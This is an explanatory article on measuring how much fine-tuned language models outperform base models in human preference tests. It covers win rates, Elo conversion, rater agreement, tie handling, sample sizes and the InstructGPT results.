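# Measuring the gap between fine-tuned and base language models with human preference tests and automated helpfulness scores

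## What is compared and what a win rate means

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from web pages, books and code, typically trillions of tokens in all. The models behind ChatGPT and similar products are fine-tuned, meaning that developers have trained a base model further to answer requests. This training should make a model more helpful, and since about 2020 researchers have tried to measure how much more. They mostly show people two answers, one from each model, and count which one people pick. Sometimes another program picks instead.

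### One request, two models

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of the base model GPT-3, and compared how the two responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3's published output was a list of similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT wrote that people went to the Moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to earth. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained that GPT-3 guesses how the text would continue if it appeared on a random web page. A page containing such a request could easily be a list of exercises, so more exercises are a good guess.

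The base model often has the information that a request calls for. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives two models the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned version of the same model, named George W. Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both outputs contain the answer, but the fine-tuned model's output is much more useful to the person asking.

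InstructGPT's fine-tuning took less than 2% of the compute and data of GPT-3's original training, so OpenAI described it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. Lambert thinks this account now fits only light fine-tuning, because frontier developers put far more compute into that stage than they used to. According to *Lecture 1* of his course, better data mixtures and an added stage called midtraining are also making base models more flexible, so a base model of 2026 may well be harder to beat than GPT-3 was. But when Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, gave the same question to the base and fine-tuned versions of a recent three-billion-parameter model, the base version still treated it as text to complete.

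### How developers fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but on example requests paired with good answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind InstructGPT, used about 13,000 prompts for this step. They found that the model's prediction error on held-out examples stopped improving after one pass through the training examples, but further passes still raised people's ratings of its answers. Measuring helpfulness therefore required looking at the answers, because prediction error was a poor guide to it.

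In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters rank several answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a single score. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point. Human preferences are thus used both to train the model and, later, to evaluate it.

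Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but skips the separate reward model. For each pair, training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with both likelihoods measured against the starting model's. DPO's training loss can improve while people's preference for the model falls. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) explain in *Preference learning made easy* that a change to the model may rank the answers in the training pairs more accurately while also shifting the model towards bad answers that appear in none of those pairs. They recommend choosing among saved versions of a model by win rate, or at least by something other than the training loss.

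Many current models are also trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. These tasks have correct answers, so nobody needs to ask which of two answers people prefer.

### What raters are asked to prefer

Most requests have no answer that can be checked against a key, such as a request for a short story about a bear at the beach. Ouyang and colleagues counted about 57% of the prompts that customers sent to InstructGPT as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% as classification or question answering. They also had raters score answers out of seven, but their main measure was which answer raters preferred. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course, gives the usual reason for comparing answers, which is that people can reliably tell which of two is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves.

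These tests have not used a fixed definition of "helpful", so preferences in two studies may not reflect the same judgement. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters that a helpful answer follows the user's intention and helps with the task, for example by using clear language, answering the question the user meant to ask, and not rambling. In the final evaluations, though, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, so the resulting preferences mix all three. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues largely let crowdworkers rely on their own intuition about what "helpful" meant, but added that lying isn't helpful.

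### Counting wins and ties

The win rate of model A against model B is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer A's answer. At 50%, the raters show no overall preference.

Comparing a model's best answers with its ordinary ones gives a rough sense of scale for win rates. If all raters would rank the model's possible answers in the same order, without ties, the better of two sampled answers beats a fresh third answer two times out of three. The best of n answers wins n/(n + 1) of the time, so a win rate of 85% is about what one gets by picking the best of five or six. Zhang and Ranganath derive a more general figure for a model that has perfectly learned to imitate the preferred answer from pairs of its own outputs. Its win rate over the original model is 50% plus twice the variance, averaged over prompts, in how often each original answer beats the others, so there is no gain if the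 original answers were all equally good.

How ties are counted can change a win rate considerably. With 50 wins, 20 losses and 30 ties, counting each tie as half a win gives 65%, dropping the ties gives 71%, and counting only outright wins gives 50%. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged raters to mark ties between answers of similar quality, then dropped those ties when training the reward model. Bai and colleagues had raters express the strength of each preference and left the weakest preferences out of their data. *Elo Uncovered* (2023), a study of how reliable Elo ratings of language models are, left ties to future work. Dropping ties pushes a win rate further from 50% than counting them as half-wins does, so two published figures are comparable only if they treat ties the same way.

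### From win rates to Bradley-Terry and Elo scores

With more than two models, a table of pairwise win rates soon becomes unwieldy. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, replaces it with one score s per competitor:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Put another way, the log-odds of winning equal the difference in scores:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = s(A) − s(B)

The Bradley-Terry assumption rules out cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also determines the win rate for every indirect comparison. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5), so A must beat C 77.8% of the time. Real choices may not follow this rule. Zhang and Ranganath trained two kinds of predictor on the same choices, one that scores each answer separately, as Bradley-Terry requires, and one that sees both answers together. On the OpenAssistant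 data, where raters had ranked all the answers to a prompt in a single order, separate scoring was more accurate (82.8% against 80.5%). On Anthropic's pairwise data, it was less accurate (81.4% against 85.2%). A trained classifier had relabelled the choices in both datasets, so these results are indirect evidence about people's preferences.

An Elo score is a Bradley-Terry score on the scale that chess players use:

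P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), where D is A's lead in Elo points

Bai and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, so the difference in their version must be the opponent's lead. One unit of log-odds equals 400/ln 10 Elo points, or about 174. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) also uses this conversion to turn reward-model scores into Elo.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, which gives odds of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67 to 1. Multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds (about 1.73) by 400/ln 10 gives a gap of about 301 Elo points. Ouyang and colleagues report a margin of error of ±3 percentage points, which corresponds to a range of about 263 to 346 Elo points.

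| Win rate | Odds | Log-odds | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 64% | 1.8 to 1 | 0.58 | 100 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 191 |
| 85% | 5.7 to 1 | 1.73 | 301 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 | 512 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 798 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 | 1,200 |

Win rates compress the differences between models near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 55% equals 35 Elo points, while a rise from 94% to 99% equals 320. Two fine-tuned models that beat a weak base model 97% and 99% of the time therefore look almost equal, although the gap between them may be large. Switching to Elo doesn't really solve this, because the estimate then depends on very few losses. In a test of 200 comparisons, one loss gives a lead of about 920 points and four losses give about 676, so three votes change the result by more than 240 points. With no losses, the estimate is infinite. Careless raters also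 limit how high a win rate can go. If one vote in twenty is a random click, a model whose every answer is better still wins only 97.5% of the time.

### Why the win rate and not some other number

Zhang and Ranganath proved that an evaluation based on preference data alone can take very few forms. They consider a distribution of prompts, a model, an opponent, and the probability that a rater prefers one given answer to another. They then impose two conditions.

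The first is preference-consistency. With a single prompt and a single answer from each side, the evaluation may depend only on the probability that raters prefer the model's answer, and it must respect the order of those probabilities. The second, prevalence-consistency, makes prompts and answers count in proportion to how often they occur, so that the result for a mixture is the weighted average of the results for its parts. Any evaluation that meets both conditions is an average of

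h(P(raters prefer the model's answer to the opponent's))

over the prompts, the model's answers and the opponent's answers, where h is some fixed increasing function. The proof is short: the first condition settles the value for a single pair, and the second forces every mixture of pairs to be a weighted sum of such values. If h leaves the probability as it is, the average is the ordinary win rate. If h takes the log-odds, and the Bradley-Terry model holds, it is the difference between the two models' average scores, which is what RLHF tries to raise.

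The theorem does not specify h, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A beats the opponent 70% of the time on every prompt, while model B wins 99% of the time on half the prompts and 35% on the rest. A has the higher ordinary win rate, 70% to 67%, but B has the higher average log-odds, 1.99 to 0.85. Under the Bradley-Terry model, every strictly increasing h favours the same ideal model, but that is little help in ranking two imperfect ones.

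One can also reject the conditions. For example, someone who cares mostly about a model's worst answers has no reason to weight answers by how often they occur. The result covers only preference data, so it doesn't apply to checking facts or running code that a model wrote.

### Prompts, opponents and raters

A win rate is an average over prompts, so a different set of prompts gives a different win rate for the same two models. If a fine-tuned model wins 95% of the time on direct instructions and 55% on passages that need continuing, a test with nine instructions to every passage gives 91%, and the reverse mix gives 59%. Most of the test prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' study came from customers writing for early InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they ran a second test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The preference for InstructGPT held on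 those prompts too.

The opponent matters just as much. Raters preferred the same InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with a few worked examples placed before the request 71% of the time. Changing the opponent reduced InstructGPT's lead from about 301 Elo points to about 156.

Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted win rates unchanged. A lead of 301 points can therefore separate two poor models or two excellent ones. Reward model scores also lack a natural zero, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose one, and used the average score of their raters' own written answers.

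The Elo gap between two models also depends on the raters. If raters disagree more or choose less carefully, the win rate moves towards 50% and the gap shrinks, even if the answers stay the same. Bai and colleagues found that their Elo scores were closer together than those of comparable models in an earlier Anthropic experiment. They attributed this mainly to a change in how they sampled the answers, but thought that the pool of crowdworkers might also have changed, or that the workers might have come to expect more after weeks of talking to better models.

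## How a human preference test is run

Before voting begins, testers must choose the prompts, the raters and what to compare the model against. The usual procedure comes largely from three projects from 2020 to 2022: OpenAI's work on summaries, its InstructGPT study and Anthropic's study of a chat assistant. Tests from 2025 and 2026 mostly follow it, though some use experts as raters and collect several votes on each pair of responses.

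### Prompts and answers

The test prompts must be new to the fine-tuned model. Ouyang and colleagues therefore never used the same customer's prompts for both training and testing, because one customer may send many similar requests. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt. Raters could skip a request if they had no idea what its writer wanted, and they marked the intent of about 8% of test prompts as unclear.

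In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had models summarize Reddit posts. They chose forums that a general reader could follow and kept only posts with a human-written summary of 24 to 48 tokens, which limited the influence of length. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write tasks based on their own jobs. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

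Each model then answers every prompt. A model's answers vary from run to run, so testers fix the sampling settings and decide how many answers to collect. Stiennon and colleagues had every model take the most probable token at each step, because this worked better than random sampling. Patwardhan and colleagues collected three answers per prompt from each model and gave each answer to three experts, for nine gradings per prompt for each model. With only one answer per prompt, random variation in sampling adds to the noise in the result.

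Testers with many models rarely compare every pair directly. Ouyang and colleagues compared most of their models with the largest SFT model because its performance was near the middle of the group. This keeps most win rates away from 0% and 100%, where the estimated gap is least reliable.

### Hiding which model wrote what

Raters shouldn't know which model they are judging. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for comparing a baseline, an SFT model and a model with both SFT and DPO. Raters see the models labelled only "A" and "B", and the researchers reassign the letters at random for every prompt. Raters read the answers as raw text with the formatting symbols visible, and the researchers instruct them to judge content rather than presentation.

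Raters can sometimes tell which model wrote a response even when its name has been removed. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models used many em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person and that Grok occasionally called itself Grok. They left these clues in because removing them would have changed the work the experts were judging. The problem is probably worse with a base model, which may respond to a question with more questions. A rater who has seen a few dozen pairs will soon recognise this pattern.

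Randomizing the order of the two answers matters because raters may favour a position. In Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have supplied more of the second answers, or raters may have favoured what they read last. Suppose raters pick the second answer regardless of content in 5% of votes, and prefer model A in 85% of the rest. A then wins 85.75% of votes if always shown second, 80.75% if always shown first, and 83.25% if the order is random. Randomizing stops the bias from favouring either model, but the votes cast regardless of content still pull the result towards 50%.

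Response speed can also reveal which model is answering, and delays may annoy raters. Some of the systems in Bai and colleagues' study wrote several answers, usually 16, and showed only the one that a reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers complained that these chats were slower, and Anthropic raised their pay to compensate. Testers can hide differences in speed by holding back both answers until the slower model has finished, or by collecting all the answers in advance.

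### The question and the scale

In Ouyang and colleagues' final evaluation, raters graded each answer and marked any faults from a list before ranking all the answers to the prompt. For borderline cases, the researchers told them to imagine which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Raters could rank a much more helpful answer above a slightly more truthful one, unless the subject was something like medical advice. When the team collected training data, raters put helpfulness first, so the researchers trained and tested the model on somewhat different standards.

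Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what they understood from each summary, without having seen the post, before comparing the summaries. This exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story might have missed.

Detailed ratings can influence the overall choice if they come first. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a test of speech systems, reverses Ouyang and colleagues' order. Raters make an overall choice, and the software locks it before showing the detailed questions. It is also unclear how much the detailed questions add. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues found in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) that outside raters' scores on many separate qualities largely reflected a single overall impression.

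The answer scale can be a plain choice between A and B, a choice with a tie option, or a graded preference. Stiennon and colleagues used a nine-point scale, from confidence that one summary was better to confidence that the other was. Wang and colleagues used six points, from "much better" to "slightly better" for each answer, plus an option for when both answers were useless. They left out ties so that raters would not default to a neutral answer and would look harder for small differences.

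Grading each answer separately is a weaker substitute for comparing pairs, because raters use grades differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, raters' average grades ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and the share of grades at either extreme ranged from 10% to 81%. Raters agreed more when they compared pairs. Separate grades also miss small differences. Wang and colleagues' raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs to which they had given equal helpfulness grades.

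### Finding and checking raters

OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, using 75% agreement as a soft cutoff.

Stiennon and colleagues paid candidates to train on a shared set of summaries, with immediate feedback on some of them, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. During the project, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare raters and dismiss the weakest. To check whether the raters' standards drifted, the researchers included summaries from the same SFT model alongside human-written ones in most batches. The raters' preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

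Bai and colleagues found that such checks didn't suit free conversation. They tried having crowdworkers review each other's chats, but workers who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between the answers was harder. Selecting workers by agreement would have removed some of the people who asked the most demanding questions. Instead, the researchers identified the 20 or so most prolific workers, who produced about 80% of the data, and kept those who wrote well.

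Raters of specialized work need expertise in it. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years in the occupation, an interview, a background check and a quiz, and their experts spent over an hour on each comparison. Experts can also differ from crowdworkers on subjects that seem to need no qualification. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that in 48% of conversations where experts judged the reply to a person in difficulty dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding, whereas no two experts ever disagreed in this way.

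### Fixed prompts and live chats

OpenAI's raters judged answers to requests that other people had written, so they had to guess what the writer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may have guessed wrong. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the crowdworkers wrote the messages themselves, so they knew what each request meant. After each message, they saw a reply from each of two models, chose one and continued the chat from there, making about four comparisons per conversation.

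Live chats also have drawbacks. Researchers can't later test a third model on the same conversation, because each of the person's messages responds to a reply chosen earlier. Both models also see the winning replies from earlier turns, which may help the weaker model by giving it good examples to imitate. Bai and colleagues paid workers to make up requests, so even these workers may not have needed the answers.

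A user's choice is good evidence of what the user wanted but weaker evidence that the answer was right, because users can misjudge how much an answer helped them. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), people solved crosswords with the help of several models and rated a fine-tuned one, TextDavinci, as significantly more helpful than the others. However, it significantly improved their letter accuracy in only one of five puzzles, and in another puzzle people did worse with either of two fine-tuned models. In the study's summarization task, users and outside raters evaluated the models differently.

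### How often raters agree

Researchers usually check raters by measuring how often two of them choose the same answer. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

| Study | Who agreed with whom | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training raters with each other | Answers to varied requests | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Held-out raters with each other | Answers to varied requests | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
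| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with researchers | Summaries | 77% ± 2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | Summaries | 73% ± 4 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with crowdworkers | Chat replies | About 63% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Experts with each other | Professional work | 71% |

This table is not a reliable ranking of the raters. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, which raises agreement. Their error bars also show one standard error, while Ouyang and colleagues' show a 95% interval, so the gap between 77% and 73% could easily be due to chance. The held-out raters in the InstructGPT study agreed more than the training raters, even though nobody had screened them. Bai and colleagues suspected that the roughly 320 comparisons behind their low figure were a poor sample.

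Agreement depends at least as much on the difficulty of the pairs as on the raters. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The researchers themselves agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons.

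Many newer studies report kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If raters pick each of two options equally often, they agree by chance 50% of the time, so Ouyang and colleagues' 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 and Bai and colleagues' 63% to 0.26. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 71.4% agreement and a kappa of 0.428, close to Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 figures, with three experts judging each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.33 from five votes on each chat turn. All five raters agreed on about a quarter of the turns.

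Correcting for chance agreement matters most when results are one-sided. Two raters who each picked the fine-tuned model 95% of the time without reading anything would agree on 90.5% of comparisons. In *PairPref* (2026), two raters agreed on 99.5% of 200 comparisons, yet kappa was zero because almost all the judgements fell into one category.

Filtering can also make raters appear to agree more than they did. Wang and colleagues initially measured a kappa of 0.489, using a version that gives more weight to large disagreements. They kept the three most similar votes on each pair, dropped pairs where those three still differed widely, and then dropped pairs with an average preference near zero. Kappa rose to 0.878. This filtering may be sensible for training data, but the higher figure covers only the votes they kept and doesn't show that the raters were that consistent overall.

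### Agreement and validity

High agreement shows that raters apply similar standards, but these may not be the intended ones. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which raters approved of summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. They kept in closer contact with raters in their own study to prevent this.

Raters can disagree often even when they work carefully. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two collections with several votes on each pair. Leaving aside splits between mild preferences, raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and found that length played a part in 38% and 44% of them, respectively, errors in the answers in 14% and 24%, and an unclear request in about a fifth. Most of the disagreement came from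 differences in taste or interpretation. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) likewise treats disagreement among experts as something to explain rather than remove.

A 70% win rate could mean that everyone prefers model A on 70% of prompts, or that 70% of people prefer it on every prompt. Distinguishing these cases requires more than one vote per comparison, but Ouyang and colleagues collected only one for most of theirs.

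Having several raters vote on each pair can help. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, individual raters agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. Two patterns of preference could produce the 72% figure, assuming researchers and raters share the same range of tastes. If about 83 in 100 people favoured one answer in every pair, the majority of three should agree with researchers 78% of the time. If everyone agreed on 44% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, the majority would do no better than one rater, at 72%. The actual result is much closer to the first case, so most pairs of summaries probably had an answer that most people preferred. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that preferences are more divided for open-ended requests.

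The study of research reports treats the 71.4% agreement between its experts as a practical limit on how often a program trained on their choices can match them. That limit seems too low. If 83 out of 100 experts preferred the same answer in each pair, any two would agree about 71% of the time, but a program that always picked the more popular answer would match a single expert 83% of the time.

### How many comparisons a test needs

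If the votes are independent, the 95% margin of error on a win rate p from n comparisons is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a preference rate of 85%, about 540 comparisons give the margin of error that Ouyang and colleagues report, 3 percentage points. At a rate of 50%, the same number of comparisons gives 4.2 points.

A few dozen comparisons are enough to show that a model with a true win rate of 85% is better than its opponent, but smaller differences take far more comparisons to detect. At the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, and about 4,900 for a true win rate of 52%. A test that easily distinguishes a fine-tuned model from its base model may therefore be much too small to rank two fine-tuned models.

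These numbers assume that each vote brings fresh information. The four comparisons from one of Bai and colleagues' conversations share a topic, a writer and a history, so they count for fewer than four. If m votes come from each conversation and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then n votes are worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, which is only an illustration, four votes are worth about 2.1, and matching 540 independent comparisons takes about 1,030 votes. The same correlation would reduce the 1,980 gradings that each model received in *GDPval*, nine on each of 220 tasks, to about 580.

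Counting the pairs in a ranking overstates the amount of data even more. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine produces 36 pairs. But nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders, so the ranking holds no more information than 18 or 19 independent yes-or-no choices. The researchers found the pairs so closely related that treating them as separate examples made the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) likewise splits each expert's ranking of three reports into three pairs, although if A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C.

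Votes from the same rater are also correlated. Suppose that raters' personal win rates for a model vary with a standard deviation of 8 points. With 20 raters contributing equally, the margin of error for the wider population can't fall below about 3.5 points, however many votes each rater casts. A tester can account for this by resampling whole raters or whole conversations instead of single votes, and recalculating the win rate each time.

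### Wrong votes

How far wrong votes pull a win rate towards 50% depends on how many there are. If raters flip a share f of their votes at random, a true win rate of p appears as

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f

If a model's true win rate is 85% and 15% of votes are flipped, then in every 100 comparisons it keeps 85% of its 85 wins (72.25) and gains 15% of the opponent's 15 (2.25). Its observed win rate is 74.5%, and its Elo lead falls from 301 points to 186. Random clicks distort the result half as much as flipped votes because half of them land on the right answer, so 30% random clicks have the same effect as 15% flipped votes.

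Noise also makes small differences harder to detect. Flipping 15% of votes turns a true 52% win rate into 51.4% and raises the number of comparisons needed to detect it from about 4,900 to about 10,000. Taking the majority of three votes on each comparison would cut the share of wrong results from 15% to about 6%. But if votes are the main cost, spreading the same number of votes over three times as many prompts still detects a small lead better. Stiennon and colleagues usually chose one vote per comparison so they could get through more comparisons.

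Correcting published win rates with this formula can fail if the error rate is taken from the agreement figures. In the InstructGPT study, raters agreed 72.6% of the time. If every pair had one right answer and raters erred independently, each rater would have been wrong about 16% of the time, and no model could have won more than 84% of comparisons. Yet InstructGPT beat GPT-3 85% of the time. Raters evidently made fewer mistakes when comparing these two models than the agreement figure implies, probably because the models' answers differed more in quality.

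### Ties and weak preferences

Whether a comparison counts as a tie depends partly on the rater. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some raters never declared a tie, while others did so in up to 25.7% of comparisons. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared 292 human verdicts with those of an automated judge and found 67 disagreements. The human and automated verdicts favored opposite answers in only 20 of these, and the other 47 disagreements were about whether a difference was large enough to count as a win.

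Some pairs are still too close to call when raters have no tie option. Wang and colleagues forced their raters to choose, but the votes on 22% of the pairs averaged to zero. Bai and colleagues told workers to click near the middle of the scale when two replies were equally good or bad, so the weak preferences they discarded probably included many ties.

Dropping slight preferences usually widens the gap between two models. Suppose raters strongly prefer model A in 40 of 100 comparisons and model B in 10, and slightly prefer each model in 25 of the remaining 50. A's win rate is 65% with all the votes and 80% with only the strong ones. But dropping slight preferences can also shrink or reverse the gap. If A wins 45 of 60 slight preferences and 15 of 40 strong ones, its win rate is 60% with all the votes and 37.5% with only the strong ones. A model that is usually a little better and occasionally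 much worse could produce this pattern.

Dropping ties also changes the mix of prompts. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied votes from a public comparison site, 30–40% of which were ties. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but hardly any more likely when the two models had similar ratings. Rating systems that ignored ties predicted later votes better, by a relative 1–3%. This supports dropping ties when the aim is to rank models. But dropping them is a poor way to estimate how often a user would notice a difference, because it discards many of the requests that both models handle equally well.

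Publishing wins, losses and ties separately, rather than as one combined figure, lets readers decide how to count ties. For example, Patwardhan and colleagues' headline result of 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 counts every tie with a human expert as a success, so it would be lower if ties counted as half-wins. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, raters mark each tie as "both good" or "both bad". In a comparison with a base model, that would distinguish prompts that model already handles well from prompts that are still handled badly after fine-tuning.

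## Results of human tests against base models

Few researchers have asked people to compare a fine-tuned model directly with a base model. The InstructGPT study of 2022 is still the most informative test, because it compared fine-tuned models with the base model they were all trained from, and readers can check its win rates against one another.

### The models and prompts behind InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues used GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). At each size, they compared the plain base model, the base model with a few-shot prefix (worked examples placed before the request), an SFT model and two RLHF models. One of the RLHF models, which they called InstructGPT, was also trained on some of GPT-3's original next-token prediction to protect its performance on standard language tests. This addition made little difference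 to raters' preferences. All the models had the same architecture, so comparing two models of the same size shows the effect of the further training alone.

OpenAI also fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0. These collections turn standard language tasks, such as classification and question answering, into written instructions. The two extra models help separate the effect of learning to follow instructions in general from that of learning to handle the requests OpenAI's customers sent.

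The main test prompts were ones that customers had written for early InstructGPT models in OpenAI's Playground, a web page for experimenting with models. The fine-tuned models had also trained on other customers' prompts from the same page, which probably gave them a further advantage over GPT-3.

The second set, from customers who were using GPT-3, may have favoured GPT-3 instead. These customers mostly wrote text that GPT-3 could usefully continue, rather than instructions, and they had little reason to keep sending it tasks that it always failed. InstructGPT kept its lead on this set, though its larger versions did slightly worse. Ouyang and colleagues left few-shot GPT-3 out of this test because the customers' prompts already prepared GPT-3 for the task.

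Neither set represents everything people ask of a language model. Over 96% of the prompts were in English, and none came from finished products that customers had built on the models. For much of the project, customers also had to join through a waitlist that started with OpenAI employees.

### InstructGPT's win rates

Besides testing models against the 175B SFT model, Ouyang and colleagues report several other direct comparisons. The 175B InstructGPT won all of these pairings, in which every opponent also had 175 billion parameters:

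| InstructGPT's opponent | InstructGPT's win rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 | 301 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% ± 4 | 230 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% ± 4 | 220 |
| SFT model | 73.4% ± 2 | 176 |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix | 71% ± 4 | 156 |

Raters also preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, whether or not GPT-3 was given the few-shot prefix. Ouyang and colleagues show this using each model's win rate against the 175B SFT model, so the comparison may be indirect. They concluded that RLHF had improved helpfulness more than making the model 100 times larger, at least on their customers' requests.

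The raters who judged these answers had also produced the training data, so the models might have learned only the tastes of about 40 people. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues hired other raters who had produced none of the data. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. They came from the same suppliers as the first group, though, so this is weaker evidence of what people in general prefer.

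GPT-3 sometimes lost because it didn't attempt the task, as in the moon landing example. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it offered four multiple-choice options and picked none of them. The researchers chose this prompt to make a point, but they didn't select the outputs. They add that GPT-3 answers the question about half the time, so whether it is competitive in this comparison could depend on the sample.

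On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarizing an article, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. It still had obvious faults. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. GPT-3 made the same mistake, answering that eating socks lets you taste enlightenment, so a model can have an 85% win rate against GPT-3 and still give answers like these.

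Fine-tuning on instructions doesn't always bring most of the gain over a base model. The FLAN and T0 models were fine-tuned on a million examples from public task collections. When raters graded answers out of seven, these models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix, but worse than the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues think this is because these collections contain mostly tasks with easily checked answers, while their customers mostly wanted open-ended writing.

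### How much of the gap a prefix removed

In log-odds, InstructGPT's win rates give it a lead of 1.73 over plain GPT-3 and 0.90 over few-shot GPT-3. The few-shot prefix therefore removed 0.84, or about 48%, of the lead. This is a rough estimate of how much of the lead came from GPT-3's failure to recognise what kind of text the user wanted. If the errors in the two win rates are independent, the 95% range is roughly 35% to 62%.

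The prefix didn't change GPT-3 itself, so any improvement came from abilities the model already had. Two of the researchers each spent only an hour with GPT-3 coming up with their two best prefixes, and the team used the one whose answers scored highest on its reward model. A longer search might have found a better prefix. But the reward model was trained on judgments from the same group of raters, so the chosen prefix may have suited their tastes particularly well.

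Subtracting one log-odds figure from another also assumes that both lie on a single scale, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. The table casts doubt on this assumption. InstructGPT won slightly more often against the SFT model than against few-shot GPT-3, so on a single scale few-shot GPT-3 should be at least as good as the SFT model. But when Ouyang and colleagues compared those two, the SFT model was clearly better.

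### Testing the Bradley-Terry model

The FLAN and T0 results allow a more precise test. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against the 175B SFT model, while T0 won 26.8% and FLAN won 29.8%. This puts InstructGPT 1.01 log-odds units above the SFT model and T0 1.00 below it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these gaps add up to 2.02, so InstructGPT should beat T0 88% of the time. The same calculation gives 87% against FLAN.

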